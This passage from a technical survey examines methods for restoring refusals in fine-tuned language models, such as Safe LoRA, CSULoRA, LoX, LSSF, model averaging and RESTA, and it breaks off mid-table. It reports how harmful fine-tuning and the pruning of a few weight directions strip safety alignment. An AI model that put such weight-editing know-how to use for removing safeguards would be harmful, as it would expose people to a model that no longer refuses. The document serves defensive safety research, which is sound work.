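The formula for Ĉ projects each column of ΔW onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Safe LoRA also describes V as a single vector in the space of all matrices, but projecting onto that vector would severely restrict every update by replacing it with a multiple of V.

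### The fast substitute mostly shrinks the update

A projector multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The substitute C does neither. For the same two alignment matrices it gives, after rounding:

```
V = diag(3, 1, 0.1)        ‖V‖ = 3.164    C = diag(2.84, 0.316, 0.0032)
V = diag(0.3, 0.1, 0.01)   ‖V‖ = 0.316    C = diag(0.284, 0.0316, 0.00032)
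```

With the larger V, C nearly triples the update in the first direction and cuts it to about 32% in the second and 0.3% in the third. With the smaller V, every factor is a tenth as large, so the first direction keeps only 28%. The directions are the same in both cases, but how much of the update remains depends on how far alignment training moved the weights.

For any V, the factor along each of its output directions equals that direction's share of V's squared size, multiplied by ‖V‖. The shares add up to 1, so the factors add up to ‖V‖. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in a large model might have weights with a root-mean-square value of 0.02, and so a norm of 82. Even if the change from alignment, V, had a norm that large, the average factor would be 82/4,096, or 2%.

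A more plausible V might have a norm of 2, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.0005 per weight. If its strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared size, as in the instruction update that Altaf measured, the largest factor would be 0.084, so no update to that matrix, whatever its rank or direction, could keep more than 8.4% of its norm. These figures are illustrative, not measured on Llama 2, but they suggest that applying C to a matrix's update nearly restores the aligned weights.

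The similarity score doesn't reflect this because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. If ΔW is the identity matrix, the score is 0.64 for both versions of V above, although the second version shrinks the update ten times more. An update entirely in the third direction scores 1, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged, even though alignment barely changed the weights in that direction.

With a full-rank update, the score may also carry little information about the fine-tuning. If the update spreads evenly over all output directions, its score depends only on V, so harmful and harmless data would produce the same score. That score would be about 0.71 if V resembled random noise, and lower if V were more concentrated. Real full-parameter updates are stronger in some directions, so their scores would vary somewhat, but a threshold chosen for LoRA could still select almost all of the matrices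 for projection or almost none.

### Why the exact version still appeared to work

If the exact projector is the identity, it should leave a damaged model just as damaged, but Hsu and colleagues report otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on Alpaca and on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, and compared both projections. GPT-4 rated harmfulness on the 1-to-5 scale that Qi and colleagues used, and rated answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, from 1 to 10.

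| Training data and measure | Before training | After LoRA | Exact Ĉ | Substitute C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad, harmfulness | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.18 | 1.055 |
| PureBad, MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 5.96 | 6.34 |
| Alpaca, harmfulness | 1.058 | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Alpaca, MT-Bench | 6.31 | 5.06 | 6.3 | 6.35 |

The matrix applied as Ĉ clearly was not the identity. Non-square weight matrices cannot explain this, because the adapters covered only the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B.

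A likelier explanation is that V had a lower rank in the computation than on paper. Forming VᵀV squares the singular values, so the example's ratio of 30 between the strongest and weakest directions becomes 900. As a rough guide, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can obscure directions weaker than about 1/4,000 of the strongest, and in bfloat16 the limit is nearer 1/16. An ordinary inverse is unreliable for those directions. A pseudoinverse usually treats singular values below a cutoff as zero, which makes Ĉ a projector onto only the stronger directions. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), which uses the same formula to measure how far adapters depart from alignment, specifies a pseudoinverse. Hsu and colleagues write an ordinary inverse and report neither the rank of V nor the numerical precision.

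Even a truncated projector would need to remove much of the update to produce these results. If it kept half the output directions, an update with no particular orientation would retain about 71% of its norm. The scores in the table are much closer to those of the untouched model than that reduction would suggest. Either the projector kept few directions, the LoRA updates lay mostly in directions it removed, or numerical error made the projector inaccurate. The trace of Ĉ, the sum of its diagonal entries, would help distinguish these cases, because a true projector's trace equals the number of directions it keeps. Until someone reports the trace, the comparison is weak evidence for exact projection.

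### Results with LoRA adapters

Safe LoRA's best results come from a task the model could not already do well. Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples. They scored the summaries with Rouge-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and measured attack success rate (ASR) by checking responses against a list of refusal keywords.

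On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapters. Projecting them cut the harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.297, while Rouge-1 fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 35% of the adapters needed projection. The table also includes Gemma, Google's open model, and shows the share of the task gain that remained.

| Model | Rouge-1 before / after LoRA / repaired | ASR before / after LoRA / repaired | Task gain kept |
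|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34% / 50.66% / 49.79% | 3.03% / 45.45% / 8.79% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.66% / 49.37% / 49.04% | 6.36% / 20.61% / 10.30% | 98% |
| Gemma | 32.38% / 49.95% / 46.49% | 2.12% / 93.33% / 32.42% | 80% |

Both Llama models kept nearly all of the task gain and recovered most of their refusals, though Llama 2 still answered almost three times as many harmful requests as before training. Gemma recovered far fewer of its refusals. When the summarisation data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 9.70% to 3.94%, close to its original level, without reducing its summary score.

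These results show that changing a few adapters can restore refusals while preserving task performance, but not that the direction of the projection matters. If C shrinks an update almost to zero, projecting seven adapters is nearly the same as deleting them, and the other 57 can still retain what the model learned about summarisation. The missing control is to delete the same seven adapters and compare the scores.

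The number of adapters to project also depended on the data. Hsu and colleagues projected 18 adapters when 30% of the training examples were harmful, and ASR fell to about 9%. When 50% were harmful, they projected 34, and ASR fell to about 10%. Someone repairing a model without knowing its training data would not know how many to project. For the purely harmful PureBad data they projected every adapter, arguing that the projected and original weights were unusually far apart. But their distance measure also grows with the size of the update, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the update's direction is unsafe.

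Later tests with LoRA were less favourable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, then applied Safe LoRA to the finished adapters. On Llama, it cut ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, so that Safe LoRA projected almost every adapter, lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, near the rate before fine-tuning. This would be expected if projecting everything undoes the training.

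### The test on full fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues tested full-parameter training once, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 100 PureBad examples. They followed the settings of their LoRA experiment on the same data, in which they had projected every adapter.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | MT-Bench | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.058 | 6.31 | 3.03% |
| After full fine-tuning | 4.71 | 4.325 | 95.45% |
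| After Safe LoRA | 1.05 | 6.401 | 3.03% |

Safe LoRA restored refusals completely on these measures, as the second test of transfer requires. But the repaired model is almost indistinguishable from the untouched one. Setting ΔW to zero would have given a harmfulness score of 1.058, an MT-Bench score of 6.31 and the same ASR, without any alignment matrix.

The experiment also couldn't test whether projection preserves task gains, because there were none. Training on harmful examples lowered the MT-Bench score by about two points, so undoing the training improved both safety and quality. Alpaca has the same drawback, even with LoRA. Training on it lowered the score from 6.31 to 5.06. In Hsu and colleagues' main comparison, Safe LoRA raised the score to 5.62 and reduced the attack success rate from 86.67% to 6.67%.

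A small C would produce the close match with the untouched model, but the match doesn't prove that C is small. Hsu and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the ratio of the norm of CΔW to the norm of ΔW, or by repeating the summarisation experiment with all weights trained. They also don't specify what happened to the embeddings and normalisation weights. If a vector of normalisation weights is treated as a one-column matrix, its exact projector keeps only one of 4,096 directions.

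Safe LoRA lowered task accuracy when other researchers trained models on a useful task. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, and Safe LoRA then lowered it to 13.5%, erasing the entire gain. The harmfulness score, here on a different scale, rose from 0.350 to 0.637 with fine-tuning and fell to 0.358 with Safe LoRA, almost its starting value. In a direct comparison on fully fine-tuned models, covered in the section on merging, Safe LoRA cut GSM8K accuracy from 43.06% to 22.61%.

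### CSULoRA replaces the cut with graded shrinking

CSULoRA (Closest Safe Update Low-Rank Adaptation) avoids both algebraic problems by using only the stronger directions of V and gradually shrinking the rest of the update instead of discarding it. It is designed for finished LoRA adapters and needs no further training or safety data (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, *CSULoRA*, 2026).

CSULoRA starts from the same alignment matrix V as Safe LoRA. It keeps the strongest output directions and the strongest input directions, enough of each to account for 95% of V's squared Frobenius norm. For V = diag(3, 1, 0.1), the first direction accounts for 89.9% and the first two for 99.9%, so CSULoRA keeps two. The projectors onto the output and input directions are both diag(1, 1, 0), and they stay the same if V is ten times smaller.

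The two projectors, P_L for outputs and P_R for inputs, divide the update into four blocks. One lies inside the alignment directions on both sides, two lie inside on one side only, and the last lies outside on both. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by a factor γ:

```
γ = 1 / (1 + λ)
λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 · E_total)
```

Here E is the squared size of a block or of the whole update. The formula comes from keeping the corrected update as close as possible to the original, with a penalty λ on what remains in each of the three other blocks. A block that makes up most of the update shrinks more than a minor one, but doubling the entire update changes none of the factors.

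Suppose all nine entries of a three-by-three update equal 1. The inside block then has squared size 4, the two mixed blocks have 2 each and the outside block has 1. The denominator is 4 + 0.05 × 9 = 4.45, which gives:

```
Before:  [ 1  1  1 ]      After:  [ 1     1     0.69 ]
         [ 1  1  1 ]              [ 1     1     0.69 ]
         [ 1  1  1 ]              [ 0.69  0.69  0.82 ]
```

The block outside the subspace on both sides shrinks less than the mixed blocks because it is smaller. How much CSULoRA shrinks a block therefore depends directly on how much of the update the block contains, and only indirectly on how unrelated the block is to alignment. The 0.05 term also limits λ to 20, so every block keeps at least 1/21, or about 5%, of its original size.

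Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on rank-16 adapters for the attention matrices. The training data contained 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The researchers measured performance on the intended task with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints. They estimated attack success rate (ASR) by searching for refusal phrases in replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

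| Model and version | IFEval average | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 73.57% | 2.69% |
| After LoRA | 82.96% | 60.58% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, before training | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| After LoRA | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| CSULoRA | 85.78% | 1.35% |

CSULoRA brought ASR slightly below its original level on both models. It kept 60% of the task gain on Llama, and on Gemma the repaired model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned one. Reducing ASR while keeping much or all of the task gain is better evidence of repair than a return to the untouched model's scores.

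The comparison does not establish that gradual shrinking is better than projection. Safe LoRA nearly matched CSULoRA on Gemma, and its failure on Llama may be due to the threshold of 0.5, the default in the released code. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried 0.35, which selected so few matrices that the model hardly differed from ordinary LoRA. They did not report results for a higher threshold. They used one training seed per model and did not test whether the models refused harmless requests. Such refusals had risen sharply in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment with Safe LoRA.

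Only CSULoRA's last step needs a low-rank update. The alignment matrix, the two projectors, the four blocks and the shrinking formula are all defined for an update of any rank. The last step is there because splitting a rank-r update into blocks and scaling them separately can raise its rank to as much as 2r, so the method finds the closest rank-r matrix and factors it back into B and A. For a full update, a user would skip this step and add the corrected matrix directly to the aligned weights.

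The projection could still shrink a full-rank update by a different amount than a LoRA update. In the instruction update that Altaf measured, 54.1% of the directions held 90% of the squared size. If V is similar, reaching 95% would take more directions. If it takes 60% on each side, and a full update spreads evenly over all directions, the block inside those directions holds 36% of the update's squared size, and the formula leaves the corrected update with about 80% of its original norm. A LoRA update could lie mostly outside the alignment directions and shrink far more.

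CSULoRA would therefore be much less likely than Safe LoRA to erase a full update, but it might leave most of the damage to refusals in place. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested only adapters, so its effect on fully fine-tuned models is unknown. They also caution that the difference between aligned and base weights may mix safety with everything else the model learned in instruction tuning. If so, even a projector that works as intended could preserve the wrong part of the update.

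## Whether safety occupies a few separable weight directions

Refusals depend heavily on a small number of weight directions, but ordinary fine-tuning also relies on many of those directions. Several research groups have destroyed or restored refusals by changing a few directions in each matrix. But in the most direct test on fully fine-tuned models, projecting onto or away from such directions raised or lowered harmfulness and task performance together.

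The two findings are compatible because they test different things. Changing a direction and measuring the effect on refusals is enough to show that the direction matters for refusals. A projection method works only if, in addition, the task gain lies in other directions.

### Small regions that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version for weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability. They scored each weight on two datasets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The score multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They selected the weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the harmless instructions.

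They treated directions in a similar way. If X holds the inputs that a matrix W receives on a set of examples, the singular value decomposition of WX gives the output directions that W uses most on those examples. With Πˢ as the projector onto the strongest directions for refusals and Πᵘ as the projector onto the strongest for harmless answers, the part they removed from W was:

```
(I - Πᵘ) Πˢ W
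```

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to nearly 100%. Removing directions had a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues removed the top 6 refusal directions from each matrix, keeping any part that overlapped with the top 96 harmless directions, ASR on plain harmful requests rose to 71%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed at 0.58.

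Without the subtraction, removing the single strongest refusal direction cut accuracy on the six tasks to 0.38, about what guessing would score (0.375). The direction that mattered most for refusals was therefore one the model also needed for those tasks. The 3% figure also includes models whose accuracy fell as low as 0.50, a loss of about 40% of their performance above chance.

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores while fine-tuning the 7B model on Alpaca, but this mostly failed to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, ASR was 91% with nothing frozen, 91% with 48% of the weights frozen and 85% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only in runs of ten examples, where freezing the largest share of weights reduced ASR from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so,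 a method that only keeps updates out of the original safety region would not block those routes.

### A few directions of the alignment change

In *LoX* (Low-Rank Extrapolation), Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the safety subspace in the alignment matrix V, the aligned weights minus the base weights. They aligned Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimisation on up to 65,600 examples, then added only the strongest k directions of V to the base model. The smallest k that brought ASR within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's was 6 for the model with the most alignment data and 3 for the others they tested.

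V itself was not low-rank. Its top 10 directions held 38.7% of its norm on average, or roughly 15% of its squared norm, and even 2,000 directions held 96.4% of the norm. A few directions were enough to produce refusals on 100 test requests, but most of the alignment change lay outside them.

LoX strengthens those few directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

```
W_LoX = W_base + V + α · (top k directions of V)
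```

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, this lowered the ASR after later fine-tuning from 52% to 7% on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and from 32% to 9% on Alpaca. After training on GSM8K mathematics problems, the ASR fell from 11% to 0% and accuracy fell from 37.07% to 36.47%. Perin and colleagues list no adapter settings for these runs. In most of their comparisons, strengthening all of V worked less well than strengthening a few directions, and it produced broken text sooner.

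The gains from LoX varied. After training that teaches the model to be absolutely obedient, three LoX runs had ASRs of 12%, 38% and 77%. On a Llama model aligned with less data, LoX made this attack more successful. LoX also lowered the strongly aligned model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any fine-tuning, and some of that model's refusals became just "No".

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank directions to repair a model after fine-tuning. It trains the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reverses the resulting weight change to get a safety vector. To choose the directions, it records the aligned model's outputs on 128 harmful requests with refusals and takes the strongest output directions of each matrix. It then projects the safety vector onto those directions and adds the result to the fine-tuned weights.

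Zhou and colleagues tested this on full-parameter training with 50,000 Chinese medical dialogues. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 11% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. LSSF raised that to 99% and lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.44 to 0.42. RESTA, which adds a safety vector without the projection, reached 91% refusals but lowered BLEU to 0.18. Zhou and colleagues do not report the aligned model's BLEU before fine-tuning, so the share of the task gain that survived is unknown.

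The paper's best evidence for separation comes from training all the weights of the same Llama model to resist jailbreaks. It compares the trained model with the original model plus only the projected part of the weight change. The last two columns show scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and IFEval, an instruction-following test.

| Model | AdvBench refusals | BBH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
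| Original | 87% | 68.29 | 81.65 |
| After full safety training | 98% | 20.03 | 35.01 |
| Original plus projected change | 98% | 68.52 | 81.88 |

The projection kept the extra refusals and dropped the side effects. Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a random projector of the same rank or a uniformly smaller change, either of which would show whether the choice of directions was responsible. Their proof that the subspace excludes the damaging part of the safety vector assumes that this part never becomes a strong direction in the model's outputs.

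The safety subspace is also not always small. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the share of directions that LSSF kept differed by more than 30 percentage points between two attention matrices, so it kept over 30% of the directions in at least one of them.

### How much of an update a small subspace holds

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so a subspace of k dimensions contains k/d of the total on average. The same is true of every column of an unstructured update, whatever its rank. A safety subspace of 41 directions out of 4,096 would therefore contain about 1% of the update's squared norm, and the part of the update in that subspace would have about 10% of the full update's norm.

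Projecting the update onto that subspace would nearly restore the aligned weights, because it would keep only about 1% of the update's squared norm. Keeping half would take 2,048 directions, which is too many to call a small safety subspace. Projecting the update away from the subspace would keep 99.5% of its norm, so refusals would return only if the damage were concentrated in that 1%.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) turns this reasoning into a formal model of harmless fine-tuning. If updates were random and the directions that matter for alignment formed a small fixed subspace, the chance of significant overlap between the two would be exponentially small, and narrow fine-tuning would be safe. Real fine-tuning systematically contradicts this prediction, so either the updates aren't random or safety isn't confined to a small fixed subspace.

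Perin and colleagues looked for such structure by adding V to the update from GSM8K training and measuring the share of the combined norm in V's strongest directions. The share fell after fine-tuning, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning counteracts the safety directions. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning only added norm in other directions. The last column below assumes an unrelated update spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, with a norm 1.5 times that of V, a factor that was fitted rather than measured.

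| Top directions of V | Share before fine-tuning | Share after, measured | Share after, unrelated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.79 |

An update unrelated to the safety directions would produce nearly the same figures, so the measurements are weak evidence that fine-tuning reversed the alignment change. Fine-tuning may instead have added a larger change to it.

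### Projecting real updates, with random controls

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether these subspaces separate harmful learning from useful learning. They used Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. For each matrix, they compared the top k output directions of V with two controls of the same size, one drawn at random from V's own singular directions and one from a random matrix. They repeated the tests on two Llama models with a narrower reference, the change from training a base model only on safe answers.

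Their appendix describes the training as full fine-tuning, with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00001, one pass over the data and no adapter rank, so the result applies to full-parameter updates. The experiments ran on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, but the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a 7-billion-parameter model take more than 50 gigabytes even at 16 bits. The largest runs presumably used some memory-saving technique that the appendix leaves out.

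Ponkshe and colleagues trained each aligned model in two separate runs, one on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and one on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. They then projected both updates onto the top k directions. The share of each update's squared size that remained rose linearly with k, as the k/d rule predicts for an unstructured update. This share was the same for mathematics and harmful data, and for V's directions and the random directions. Rounding in bfloat16 may have contributed to this result by adding weak, scattered directions to the updates.

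The projected models' behaviour did depend on which directions the projection kept. Each projection in the next table keeps a quarter of the directions, and the random directions come from the random matrix. The figures, calculated from the published scores, are the percentages of two fine-tuning effects that remained after projection. These effects are the rise in GSM8K accuracy after mathematics training and the rise in harmfulness, on a 1-to-5 scale, after harmful training.

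| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, both effects were roughly twice as large with the top directions as with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along V's strongest directions, whether helpful or harmful. Confining an update to those directions would make it no safer than keeping a random part of equal size.

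The three larger models fit this account less well. Their top directions amplified harmfulness much more than mathematics, so these directions may carry something specific to safety. This evidence is weak because mathematics training raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in these models, and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point. A one-point difference changes the Qwen2.5-7B figure by 14 percentage points.

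If the hint were right, removing the top directions should lower harmfulness faster than task performance. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, which is more realistic because a single update contains both kinds of learning. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing V's top directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but lowered accuracy more.

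The tabulated scores for the mixture rise with the number of directions, so they seem to show the effect of keeping directions rather than removing them. They support the same conclusion. Training on the mixture raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping half the directions gave 25% and 2.15, both for the top directions and for the random-matrix control. Keeping the top half preserved 14% of the mathematics gain and 45% of the rise in harmfulness on Qwen2.5-7B, but 50% and 31% on Llama-3.2-1B. Because this filter favours harmfulness on one model and the task on the other, it is not a usable defence.

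Ponkshe and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Projection left the MMLU scores of the two smaller Qwen models almost unchanged and didn't make them refuse many harmless requests. Neither projecting single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B nor aligning Llama-3.2-1B with direct preference optimisation produced a cleaner separation.

### Overlap between updates

The projection tests cover only directions identified from V or the narrower safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing the strongest output directions of different updates. Their overlap measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random 41-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.01 on average.

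If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should undo the weight changes that alignment made there, so the changes from alignment and harmful training should overlap more than any other pair. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but alignment and harmful training did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, mathematics and harmful training overlapped most.

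That result could partly reflect the set-up. The mathematics and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same training settings, while V came from a developer's much longer training. But this difference doesn't explain the results for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, where the strongest overlap was between mathematics training and the safety tuning.

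This doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Mou and colleagues that LoRA safety updates are almost perpendicular to a model's main directions, because they compared those updates with the original weights rather than with updates from other tasks.

### Gradients, inputs and curvature

Other work finds a different kind of low-rank structure, in safety gradients. Zhang and colleagues report that these gradients occupy few directions, while gradients for mathematics and code occupy many. According to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), the gradient from one general refusal example nearly spans the directions of a whole batch of safety examples.

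A finished update is the sum of many gradient steps, each computed from different weights. The sum can have a higher rank than any single step. For example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have rank 1, but their sum has rank 2. Safety gradients can therefore be low-rank throughout training even if no small fixed subspace separates safety from the task in the finished update. Each safety gradient gives a direction that strengthens refusals from the current weights, but task training may also move the weights along that direction.

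Some training methods recalculate the directions as the weights change. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does so to protect general ability during safety training. Every K steps, it computes gradients on reference examples of general skills, and it removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the span of those gradients. The guarantee is first-order, so it holds only for small steps, and it weakens between recalculations. Ponkshe and colleagues tested fixed subspaces on finished updates, so their results don't rule out such methods. They accept that a single direction can control refusals in a given model, but argue that it may not keep that role after fine-tuning.

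Their weight projections also restricted only output directions. Two changes can share an output direction and still respond to different inputs. Suppose harmful requests reach a matrix as (1, 0) and mathematics problems as (0, 1), and fine-tuning produces this update:

```
ΔW = [  0   0 ]
     [ -1   2 ]
```

The update changes the second output by −1 for harmful requests, which weakens refusals, and by +2 for mathematics, which improves the answers. A projection on the output side must keep or remove both changes, but one on the input side can remove the change for harmful requests, whose input is (1, 0), and keep the improvement in mathematics.

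Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts activate overlapping directions, and that two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to mathematical prompts. An input-side constraint would have to rely on whatever difference remains between the directions that the two kinds of prompt activate.

Squared size is also an imperfect guide to damage, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Curvature measures this sensitivity. For a small change x from a minimum along a direction with curvature c, the loss rises by about ½cx². For example, an update might move the weights by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 and by 1 along a direction with curvature 1. Each part raises the loss by about 0.5, although the first holds only about 1% of the squared size. A projection that ranks directions by their share of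 V could miss the first part entirely. A constraint based on curvature would target it, but would need curvature estimates for billions of weights, and those estimates can go out of date as the weights change.

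## Adding safety vectors, merging models and reverting selected weights

Some safety methods add, average or reset individual weights instead of finding a subspace, which works for an update of any rank. In a direct comparison on fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of these methods, IRR, kept almost all of the task gain and restored nearly all refusals of plain harmful requests. But the comparison left out the simplest alternative, shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, so it doesn't show how much the more elaborate methods improve on it.

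The two-by-two update from the first section is enough to show the three operations. Suppose that a safety vector S contains the changes that would strengthen refusals in the same four weights:

```
ΔW = [ 6  -4 ]        S = [  2   2 ]
     [ 8   3 ]            [ -4   1 ]

Average with the aligned model:   0.5 · ΔW      = [ 3  -2  ]

[ 4  1.5 ]

Add half of the safety vector:    ΔW + 0.5 · S  = [ 7  -3  ]

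[ 6  3.5 ]

Reset one opposing weight:                        [ 6  -4  ]

[ 0   3  ]
```

Averaging moves every weight back towards its aligned value. Adding the safety vector can move a weight further from it, as it does in the top-left corner. Resetting restores the aligned value of selected weights. In this example, it resets a weight that fine-tuning increased and S would decrease.

### Averaging shrinks the whole update

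Averaging gives the fine-tuned model a share λ and the aligned model the remaining 1 − λ:

```
W_merged = (1 - λ) W_aligned + λ W_fine-tuned
         = W_aligned + λ ΔW
```

The second line follows because the fine-tuned weights are the aligned weights plus ΔW. Averaging therefore multiplies every singular value of the update by λ and leaves its directions and rank unchanged. Averaging needs no safety data or base weights, and it also applies to the embeddings and normalisation weights that projection methods often leave out.

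Averaging uses no information about safety, so it is the baseline that every other post-hoc method should beat, by keeping more of the task gain at the same attack success rate (ASR). The comparison needs to include several values of λ, since averaging might do better at one value than at another.

This baseline can be strong even though it treats all weights alike. Suppose that the safety loss is lowest at the aligned weights, the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights, and both rise quadratically with distance. Keeping a share λ of the update then leaves λ² of the damage to safety and 1 − (1 − λ)² of the task gain:

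| Share of update kept | Safety damage left | Task gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 51% |

Measured by loss, halving the update would remove three-quarters of the safety damage but only a quarter of the task gain. ASR and task accuracy may not follow these figures closely, but the figures show that a repaired model can keep most of its task gain and recover many refusals without any method for separating safe changes from unsafe ones.

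In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested averaging on three aligned models and four harmless tasks. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best task performance on validation data, without considering safety. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured ASR on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues compiled, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge the answers.

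| Task | Task score: aligned / fine-tuned / averaged | ASR: aligned / fine-tuned / averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.30% / 67.84% / 69.23% | 1.22% / 12.41% / 6.38% |
| Medical dialogue | 0.5242 / 0.5711 / 0.5738 | 1.22% / 38.85% / 4.06% |
| Programming | 71.63% / 74.19% / 75.32% | 1.22% / 11.67% / 4.27% |
| Tool use | 0.8979 / 0.8989 / 0.9266 | 1.22% / 3.45% / 2.44% |

Averaging removed between 45% and 92% of the rise in attack success rate (ASR), and the averaged model scored higher than the fine-tuned model on every task. Across all twelve combinations of model and task, averaging improved the task score in nine and lowered ASR in ten. The higher task scores suggest that fine-tuning had often moved the weights past the point that works best on new problems.

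Farn and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the linear layers throughout. The formula is the same for a full update, but their results don't show which λ would suit a fully fine-tuned model or how much of its task gain would remain.

### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, short for Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic. They first fine-tune the aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting the resulting weights from the aligned weights gives a safety vector, and RESTA adds a fraction γ of it to the model that needs repair:

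```
S = W_aligned - W_harmful
W_repaired = W_fine-tuned + γ S
```

Training on harmful answers is meant to change mainly the model's willingness to refuse, which a comparison with the base weights wouldn't isolate.

RESTA's rationale is that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful task update and subtracts some amount μ of the safety vector:

```
ΔW              = task part - μ S
ΔW + γ S        = task part - (μ - γ) S
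```

If γ equals μ, the repair removes the whole safety loss. But the first equation holds for every value of μ, because the task part is whatever remains. The equation therefore doesn't show that the remaining part is harmless or determine which γ to use. Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in all their main experiments.

RESTA can reduce to averaging when the fine-tuning data are purely harmful. If fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way as the training used to make the safety vector S, then ΔW = −S, and adding γS multiplies the update by 1 − γ, which is the same as taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. RESTA can therefore improve on averaging only when the model also learns something else from the fine-tuning data.

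Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on programming and on mathematics, once with LoRA and once with full-parameter training. They made a separate safety vector for each type of training, using 100 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over the five fine-tuned models.

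| Test set | Aligned model | After LoRA | LoRA with RESTA | After full training | Full training with RESTA |
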